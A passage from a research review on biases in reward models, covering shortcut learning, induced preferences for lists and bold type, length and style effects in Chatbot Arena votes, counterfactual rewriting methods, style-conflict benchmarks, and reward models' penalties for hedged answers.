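Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a simple network with one layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Let $a$ be the strength of a feature's signal and $\mu$ a number that increases with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. To outweigh a feature that is right 90% of the time, one that is right 85% of the time needs a signal more than about 1.24 times as strong, and one that is right only 60% of the time needs a signal about five times as strong. The derivation relies on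 several approximations, and the rule identifies the dominant feature but not the size of the bias.

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and it favoured the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. They found the same kind of bias in photographs. A network trained to recognize faces that people had labelled "attractive" relied too heavily on whether the person was smiling, and one trained to classify birds relied too heavily on the background. The bird network became more accurate on birds in misleading surroundings when the experimenters removed the background's colour.

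These results suggest why a reward model might give too much weight to length and colour. Both are spread over an entire answer or picture, whereas a factual error may depend on a single word. But Hermann and colleagues studied classifiers, mostly trained from scratch. A reward model starts from a network that has already learned much about language or images, which may make some aspects of quality easy to extract too. Pretraining doesn't entirely remove the bias, since Hermann and colleagues also found it in image networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

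The length of training may also affect how much a reward model relies on a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network to sort handwritten digits into two groups, with the digit's colour as a shortcut. The network learned colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the shortcut, while updating the network on smaller batches of examples weakened it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) includes a proof, for a simplified model, that a sufficiently strong and common shortcut is learned faster than the core feature early in training. Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes through the data to avoid overfitting, so they might stop while the shortcut still dominates, though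 neither study tested this on a reward model.

Availability affects networks much as salience affects people. In the snack experiments, brightness influenced choices more than its value to the buyer warranted, but it mattered less when people had a strong preference. A network likewise relies on an available feature more than its predictivity warrants, but less so when the other feature is much more predictive.

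Salience in people differs from availability in networks in two ways. First, the features people notice most easily aren't always the ones networks learn most easily. Image networks tend to classify objects by their texture, whereas people tend to use shape, so a network may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. A reward model may therefore overweight features that no annotator noticed and ignore some that every annotator saw. Second, salience affects a person at the moment of choice and depends on the alternatives, the time available and other demands on attention, whereas availability affects a network during training. After training, the reward model gives an output the same score whatever it is compared with, and it can't use extra time to correct that score.

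### Instilling a taste for lists and bold type

The studies of length start with labels that are already biased. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, added a bias to the labels and traced it into the reward model and then the policy.

In two existing datasets, the chosen answers used more formatting than the rejected ones. In about 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, 38.8% of the chosen answers contained lists, compared with 31.7% of the rejected ones. In another dataset, where OpenAI's GPT-4 was the judge, the preference for bold type was especially strong, with 42.8% of the chosen answers using it, compared with 16.8% of the rejected ones.

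The open reward model FsfairX reproduced even slight differences in its training data. Bold type, lists, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure" were a little more common among the chosen answers, and emojis and exclamation marks a little less. Zhang and colleagues gave the model pairs of answers that were identical except for one of these features. In most pairs, it favoured the version with bold type, a list, a link or an affirmative opening, and the version without emojis or exclamation marks. Zephyr, a DPO-trained model whose preferences they measured through its output probabilities, matched its data much less closely. It favoured exclamation marks and disfavoured bold type, the opposite of the lean in its data.

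For the controlled experiment, they removed every example containing the format being tested from a dataset of GPT-4 ratings. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. After training, they measured how often the reward model scored the formatted version higher in 200 test pairs.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Lists favoured | Bold type favoured |
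|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

A few hundred pairs were thus enough to create a consistent preference. In the added pairs, the format was the only difference between the answers and the formatted answer always won, so the model could lower its loss on them only by rewarding the format. The rest of the data contained no examples of the format, so it provided no evidence against this preference. A few hundred such pairs would probably have less effect in a dataset where plain answers often beat formatted ones.

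The percentages show how consistently the model favoured a format, not how large the bonus was, because even a tiny bonus would win every pair of otherwise identical answers. The 57.5% for bold type before any pairs were added is only about two standard errors above 50%, so it is weak evidence of a bias that didn't come from the labels.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the bonus was large enough to affect what a policy produces. They used a reward model whose training data included 0.7% biased bold pairs and 1.4% biased list pairs. As they increased N from 1 to 256 in best-of-N selection, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had no added pairs, though generally by less.

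Training made the policy format its answers far more often. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that used bold type in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. One round of DPO on answers ranked by the biased reward model raised these figures to 4.2% and 44.8%. In an iterative version with the same total number of prompts, the policy wrote new answers in each of three rounds and the reward model ranked them. This raised bold type to 26.9% and lists to 55.6%. As the policy began to write more formatted answers, the reward model had more of them to rank highly in the next round.

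The added pairs may not account for all of this growth. In an earlier project, two of the same researchers and several others trained the same starting model by a similar iterative method, using a reward model with no deliberately added bias, and the trained model used bold type in 41.5% of its answers. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as strong a preference for bold type as the experimenters produced on purpose.

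## Testing whether a reward model weighs a feature more than people do

Zhang and colleagues knew that their reward model favoured bold type because they had put that preference into its training data. With a finished reward model, researchers must infer its preferences from its scores and then check whether people share them. They can correlate the scores with a feature across ordinary answers, use regression to estimate how much the feature affects human votes, or alter the feature in an answer and see how the score changes.

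### Correlation across ordinary answers

The simplest test compares the average score of answers that have a feature with that of answers that don't. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain how this can mislead. Suppose that negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment will still give the negative reviews a lower average score. Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because the larger sample will contain the same association.

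Tests on ordinary answers can also miss a bias. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, by whether the better answer was the longer or the shorter one. GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, was right 89.9% of the time when the better answer was longer and 89.3% of the time when it was shorter, so it seemed to have almost no length bias. But on RM-Bench its accuracy fell from 86.7% on the easy comparisons, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, to 45.7% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer does. The better answers in RewardBench may be easier to recognize, so style rarely decides the outcome.

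### Regression on human votes

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. In August 2024 its operators added terms for style, a method they call style control. According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big), \qquad z_s = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{s,A} - f_{s,B}}{f_{s,A} + f_{s,B}}\right)$$

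Here $\beta$ is a chatbot's strength, $f_s$ is the amount of style feature $s$ in its answer, and $\gamma_s$ is the weight voters appear to give that feature. Dividing the difference between two answers by the sum of their amounts makes it proportional, much as in the salience formula of Bordalo and colleagues. Before normalization, answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02.

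The regression estimates a separate strength for each chatbot, so a good chatbot that always writes long answers does not by itself raise the coefficient for length. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
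| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | | −0.003 |

Length has by far the largest effect. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a lead of one standard deviation in length gives a chatbot about a 56% chance of beating an equally strong one. Controlling for style changed the 2024 rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

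Each coefficient depends on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The length coefficient may likewise reflect features that nobody measured. As LMSYS points out, an answer that reasons step by step is longer and may also be more accurate.

Some of the apparent effect of length could really be an effect of quality. In a personal blog post, *chatbot arena analysis*, Liu (2026) predicted 98,000 Arena votes from 11 style features, without a term for each chatbot's strength. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in battles between closely matched chatbots, so longer answers won partly because stronger chatbots wrote them. Style still mattered in these close battles, where the 11 features ranked a random win above a random loss 58.5%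 of the time, compared with 65.6% overall.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar regression on votes from the company's chat service. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won only 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but says an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

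The weight of style also varies with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search chatbots, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 the site added terms for two more biases, towards the answer on the left and towards chatbots from the company whose chatbot had answered earlier in the conversation.

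These regressions describe only voters, but researchers could fit the same regression to a reward model's choices on the same pairs and compare the coefficients. A larger length coefficient for the model would suggest that it gives length more weight than voters do, but voters may themselves give length more weight than careful judges would.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Changing one feature of an answer and leaving the rest alone would avoid these problems. Reber and colleagues define the effect of a feature as the average change in score when an answer gains the feature and stays the same in every other way. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the answers, which cost about $60 for 25,000 film reviews. But a language model also makes changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting typos. Their method, RATE, deals with this by rewriting each answer twice:

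1. Record whether the original answer $y$ has the feature.
2. Ask the language model to reverse the feature and change nothing else, which gives $y'$.
3. Ask it to rewrite $y'$ so that the feature returns to its original state, which gives $y''$.
4. Score $y'$ and $y''$ and ignore the score of the original.

The estimated effect on one answer is then

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r_\theta(x,y'') - r_\theta(x,y') & \text{if the original has the feature} \\ r_\theta(x,y') - r_\theta(x,y'') & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

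and the average of $\delta$ over all answers is the estimated effect of the feature.

To show why the second rewrite is necessary, Reber and colleagues tested a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites was zero, as it should be. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from correlation and from a single rewrite got worse, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

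They prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption is doubtful for some features. A language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The longer version would then contain more information as well as more words, and a second rewrite would not correct for this.

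Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models. Estimates based on correlation were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The researchers conclude that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. Their estimates show how strongly the score responds to length, but they did not ask people whether the longer versions were better.

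### Comparing models with people on five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues added human judges to this method. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many general statements in place of a few specific ones). For length, structure and jargon, they used questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, mostly written by people.

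GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote it again to reduce the feature. The two rewrites formed a counterfactual pair. Some of these pairs probably differ in more than the feature. For vagueness, the researchers told GPT-4o to give a broad overview of many aspects in one version and more depth on a single aspect in the other, so the two versions also differ in content. For structure, the paper prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing lists. This may be a copying error, but it leaves some doubt about how the researchers made those pairs.

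For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. They chose a version or declared a tie, and the majority decided the label. Paid workers judged four of the features and had to justify their choices. Their pay implies about four minutes per pair, compared with 1.4 minutes in Hosking and colleagues' study. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise.

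For pair $i$ of $N$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the judges preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. Bharadwaj and colleagues define two measures:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

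Skew is how often the model favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Four open reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people favoured it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models favoured vague answers about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

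In the test of structure, the reward models chose the lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They also favoured sycophantic answers at a rate similar to people's, about half the time, but they disagreed with the majority of people on about 41% of the sycophancy pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

The average correlations of −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model come from these counterfactual pairs, so they are less open to confounding than correlations across ordinary answers. But they are averages over five quite different features, so they don't show, for example, that people liked lists but disliked jargon.

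Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement on a pair as 1 if all three judges agree and two-thirds if one dissents, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three people choosing at random would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. The judges averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so their verdict on any single pair is unreliable, and even a good model would often disagree with it. Agreement was higher for jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%). The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable, because people favoured the shorter version in about two-thirds of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, which is unlikely to be chance.

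It is harder to tell where the reward models' preferences came from. All four models were trained on the Skywork collection, which contains about 80,000 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe its labels as human preferences, but the collection combines several datasets, including HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard, and they don't report how many of the labels came from people. Without that number, a preference in the labels is not evidence that human annotators had the same preference.

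When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, the label favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the reward models favoured the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time, which is much closer to the rate in the labels than to the human judges' 20.9%. The models may have reproduced their labels fairly accurately, and the labels may not have reflected what these judges wanted. The training answers with jargon may also have been better in other ways.

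### Why a skew rate is not a weight

Like the percentages in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a skew rate doesn't show how large a bonus is. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, the reward model FsfairX gave −3.0312 to a well-formatted but false explanation of why leaves change colour and −3.0468 to a plain, correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.0156 means a 50.4% chance that a person would prefer the false answer, so FsfairX rated the two almost equally. If all 100 pairs in a test had this lead, the skew rate would still be 100%.

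Rewritten pairs usually differ in small ways besides the feature, and these differences also affect the scores. Suppose they add normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and the feature adds a fixed bonus $b$. The skew rate is then $\Phi(b/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 60.1% implies a bonus of about $0.26s$, and a rate of 89.5% implies about $1.25s$. The table shows the results for different values of $s$, along with the share of people who would prefer the feature if the bonus were correct.

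| Spread of other differences ($s$) | Bonus at 60.1% skew | Share of people | Bonus at 89.5% skew | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.13 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 56% | 1.25 | 78% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 74% | 5.01 | 99% |

The same skew rate can therefore come from a negligible bonus or a very large one.

If the comparison shows that people on the whole prefer the shorter of two versions, a reward model that gives length any bonus, however small, overweights it. The rates for length also imply that in at least a quarter of all pairs, the reward models chose the longer version and people chose the shorter one. This is good evidence that the models overweight length on these questions, and the same argument applies to jargon.

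The comparison is much less informative when people and models both like a feature. Suppose that each judge independently prefers the list 80% of the time. A majority of three will choose it in 89.6% of pairs, which is almost exactly the reward models' rate, and the correct bonus would be 1.39. But as the table shows, a model that chooses the list at that rate could have a bonus of 0.13 or 5. The low miscalibration for structure shows that models and people agree on which version is better, but they could still disagree about how much better.

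Reber and colleagues measured the size of each effect on the reward model's score but did not compare it with human judgement. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people but counted only which version each preferred. A direct test of overweighting would compare the size of the effect in both, using the model's average difference in score and the log-odds of individual human votes on the same pairs.

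### Benchmarks that set style against quality

Several benchmarks test whether a reward model still chooses the better answer when the worse one has a more appealing style. A model that ignored style would be equally accurate on RM-Bench's easy and hard comparisons.

Even a large reward model that does very well on general tests can do poorly on hard comparisons. Shinoda and colleagues tested INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that had the highest accuracy on RewardBench as of December 2025, at 96.6%. On RM-Bench, it chose correctly in 92.8% of the easy comparisons but only 52.4% of the hard ones.

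JudgeBiasBench uses rewritten answers to test seven superficial qualities: length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a third benchmark, Arena-StyleConflict, from real votes. They kept 1,000 pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. They tested five reward models on all three benchmarks, using only the hard comparisons from RM-Bench.

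| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBiasBench | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 60.0% | 73.9% | 22.9% |
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | 48.9% | 70.1% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2 7B | 58.3% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| GRM Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 70.1% | 34.1% |
| Average | 52.5% | 67.0% | 32.8% |

The benchmarks rank the models quite differently. The Skywork model scores highest on two of them but second lowest on Arena-StyleConflict. InternLM2 scores highest on Arena-StyleConflict, despite scoring lowest on JudgeBiasBench. A model that resists one conspicuous feature may therefore be susceptible to another. Results also vary by subject. On the hard RM-Bench comparisons, the five models averaged 84.7% for safety questions and only 26.1% for general chat. A plain style may count less against a response to a safety question, where a brief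 refusal is often right.

A score below 50% on Arena-StyleConflict is not enough to show that a reward model gives length more weight than voters do, because Liu and colleagues selected the pairs by how people voted. If voters chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs of equally good answers, the benchmark would keep only the other 40 pairs. A reward model that gave length exactly the weight voters gave it would choose the longer answer every time and score 0%. RM-Bench doesn't have this problem because its labels depend on correctness, so a model that scores below 50% on the hard comparisons is choosing the wrong answer more often than the right one.

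## Length and confident tone in text reward models

Arithmetic problems allow a cleaner test of the effect of length than people's votes do, because the right answer is the same however long the solution is. *One Bias After Another*, a paper by researchers at Stanford University, reports such a test on five reward models. It also tests how they respond to hedging phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". Four of the models were recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. Three of these came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose models share a training method but start from different language models, and one came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, an OpenAssistant model from 2023, starts from an older network called DeBERTa.

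### Padding a correct answer

The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers selected one correct and one wrong solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times as long, with more explanation and context but the same answer. On average, the wrong solutions had 184 words, the short correct ones 171 and the long correct ones 477. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often whether the correct one was short or long.

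| Reward model | Chose the short correct solution over the wrong one | Chose the long correct solution over the wrong one | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

When the solutions were about equally long, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance, so it could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. It chose the long correct solutions 84% of the time because they were long. This looks like high accuracy only because every long solution in the test was correct. The model would presumably have chosen long incorrect solutions just as often.

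The four newer models had the opposite bias, toward shorter solutions. They still chose a long correct solution over a concise wrong one more often than not, but padding the correct solution reduced their accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points.

The effect of padding is larger than it appears from the percentages. Suppose that a correct solution's lead over a wrong one is normally distributed across problems, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that padding changes only the mean. Accuracy is then $\Phi(m/s)$. For the AllenAI model, $m/s$ falls from 0.89 to 0.16, so padding cancelled about 82% of a correct solution's average lead. The same calculation gives 46% and 44% for the two Skywork Qwen models, and 33% for Skywork Llama.

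Some of the penalty may be justified. A small model wrote the padding and could have introduced mistakes or made the solutions confusing, and many readers would prefer the shorter of two correct solutions. But a careful reader would not choose a wrong solution because the right one is wordy. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can create a bias against them.

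### How much of the length effect is legitimate

On ordinary answers, the same four models tend to give longer answers higher scores. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and was 0.61 for DeBERTa.

Those figures mix answers to different questions, whose scores have different baselines. To separate differences between prompts from differences among answers to the same prompt, the researchers had a small model write 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. The average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.32 across all the answers together, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. About two-thirds of the overall correlation therefore came from differences between prompts, which don't matter when a developer is choosing among answers to one prompt.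 The researchers repeated the test with 807 GSM8K math problems.

| Reward model | All answers in RewardBench 2 | Answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt | Answers to the same GSM8K problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

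The first column uses rank correlation and the other two use linear correlation, so small differences between columns mean little. But on arithmetic, the newer models' scores are almost unrelated to length, even though padding reduced their accuracy considerably. When one model answers the same problem 64 times, few of its solutions are likely to be nearly three times as long as the others, so a penalty for extreme length can fail to appear in this kind of data.

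The effect of length also depends on how long the answer already is. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models on dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, then trained a small second network to predict each reward score from the answer's length alone. Predicted scores rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly among the longest.

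Zhao and colleagues treat this whole curve as bias to be removed. But a good judge's scores would follow roughly the same curve, because a very short answer often leaves something out, and adding to it helps until the question is fully answered. The human ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected followed a similar curve. Since the second network's only input is length, it can't separate a bonus for extra words from a bonus for what they contain.

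According to *One Bias After Another*, Hu and colleagues (2025) separate the desirability of an answer from the density of its information. If someone asks what to pack for a winter hike, one answer might list four items, a second might list twelve, and a third might list the same four as the first, with a sentence after each about the importance of being prepared. The second and third answers might be equally long, but only the second contains much more information than the first. A reward model that responds only to information would score the second answer highest and the third about the same as the first.

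The useful amount of detail also depends on who is asking. Someone checking a sum needs one line, while a child learning to do it may need every step, so the padded GSM8K solutions might suit that child. People who ask for a travel plan, a legal comparison or a full program usually want a long answer. A reward model given only the prompt and the answer often has too little information to determine what the user wants. In the Anthropic dialogues, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs. That preference could reflect careless judging, a real need for detail or both.

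Length can change a reward model's score enough to reverse a judgement about correctness, but the evidence does not show that current reward models favour long answers in general. Much of the correlation between length and score comes from comparing different prompts, and some of the rest is probably a fair response to the extra information in longer answers. The direction of the error also depends on the model and the task. The newer models in the arithmetic test undervalued long answers, while the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested on open-ended questions overvalued them. A single length correction for all models and questions would therefore make some of these errors worse.

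### Hedging a right or a wrong answer

Hedging is easier to isolate than length, because a few words can express doubt without changing the answer. The Stanford researchers compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. They used multiple-choice questions from four collections covering arithmetic, academic subjects, general knowledge and various reasoning tasks.

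Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ an added expression of uncertainty. The researchers argue that a sound reward model, on questions it is able to judge, should rank the four combinations as follows:

$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C+U) \;\ge\; r(I+U) \;\ge\; r(I)$$

A confident correct answer should score highest because the reader can use it without further work. A hedged correct answer is less helpful but should still score above any wrong answer. A confident wrong answer should score lowest because, unlike a hedged one, it gives the reader no reason to check. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

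The table shows the five models' results, averaged over the four collections with equal weight. The last column shows how much less often a model chose the correct answer over a confidently stated wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Chose hedged wrong over flat wrong | Chose hedged correct over flat wrong | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
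| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |

All five models preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to a hedged wrong answer, when they should have preferred the hedged one. This held in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with believable wrong answers, where it chose the hedged version 63% of the time.

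The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. Skywork Llama, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, fell from about 73% to 46%, meaning it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time.

The researchers tested whether the preference for unhedged answers depended on how a reward model judged the answer itself. They looked separately at questions where the model had scored some wrong answer above the correct one when all the answers were unhedged. By the model's own scoring, the correct answer to these questions was doubtful, so hedging it should have raised its score. The three Skywork models still preferred the unhedged version of the correct answer in 79% to 100% of cases. On MMLU, the collection of academic questions, Skywork Llama preferred it 99.7% of the time when its ranking was right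 and 98.6% of the time when its ranking was wrong, so its response to tone had almost nothing to do with its judgement of the answer.

A penalty for extra words might explain part of the result, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. For a one-word answer, the hedged sentence has eleven words and the unhedged one has four, about the same ratio as in the padding test. DeBERTa, the only model that rewards length, also lowered its scores the least for hedging. But the pattern does not hold among the four newer models, where AllenAI's model penalized padding the most and hedging the least.

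The test is also limited because it used a single hedging phrase and very short answers, whereas real chatbots usually express doubt within longer explanations. A reward model might penalize an answer that opens by admitting doubt but not one that says "some historians dispute this date" in the middle of a paragraph. The test doesn't show how the models would score the second kind.

Even so, hedging lowered scores in all five models, a more uniform effect than that of some other cues in the study. Padding, as the arithmetic test showed, raised scores in some models and lowered them in others. The researchers also added a user's suggestion, in the form "I think the answer is", to questions that the reward model had otherwise answered correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored the suggested answer between 24% of the time, for Skywork Qwen 8B, and 63% of the time, for DeBERTa.

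### What a hedge is worth to the reader

Whether this matters depends on what people do with hedged answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Twenty-five participants saw a question and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Maybe it's", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later.

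Participants relied on plain statements 86.3% of the time, emphatic ones 89.4% and hedged ones 9.5%. They evidently took plain statements as confident, so emphasis added very little.

We can use these rates to estimate when a hedge helps. In later rounds of the game, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and got nothing for looking the answer up instead. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, relying on it earns $2p-1$ points on average. At the reliance rates above, a plain answer earns participants an average of $0.863(2p-1)$ points and a hedged one $0.095(2p-1)$. When $p$ is 0.9, the plain answer earns 0.69 points and the hedged one 0.08. When $p$ is 0.3, the plain answer loses 0.35 points and the hedged one 0.04.

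Under this scoring, a plain answer is better if it is more likely right than wrong, and a hedged one is better otherwise. That supports the order the Stanford researchers proposed. The threshold depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as in medicine, hedging is better even for some answers that are more likely right than wrong.

Misplaced confidence also harmed people's later decisions more than needless hedging did. In the later rounds, separate groups of 25 people answered 50 questions each, saw the complete replies and learned after each question whether they had decided well. Among the first 20 questions, one group received five confidently worded wrong answers, and another received five hedged correct answers. The tone of all the other replies matched their accuracy. On the last 30 questions, the group given confident wrong answers made the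 right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the group given hedged correct answers. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to filter out careless responses, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Earlier tests of confident language

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that a DeBERTa reward model, which the Stanford group later included in its study, penalized expressions of doubt. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with replies that contained only an opening phrase and no answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

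Under the Bradley–Terry model, these differences mean that the average plain opening would outscore the average hedged one 99.7% of the time. But when the replies contained actual answers, as in the later study, DeBERTa scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one only 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the collection. The 2024 scores probably overstate how much tone matters in normal use, since those replies had no content to evaluate.

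Zhou and colleagues also searched the model's training data for emphatic and hedged phrases, and found that annotators disfavored hedging but did not favor emphasis. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons between different kinds of text, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

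This is weak evidence that annotators undervalued doubt. Writers and language models tend to hedge when they don't know the answer, so hedged texts may have lost because they were worse. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers in an experiment, which gives better evidence of a human bias.

The labels' preference for plain text over hedged text is also far too small to explain DeBERTa's scores by itself. A difference of about nine percentage points implies a bonus of 0.2 to 0.4 for plain text, depending on how one reads the figure, but the model's scores differed by 5.9. Training may have added the rest of the gap, as it can when a feature is easy to extract from the text. The replies without answers may also have been so unlike the training data that their scores mean little.

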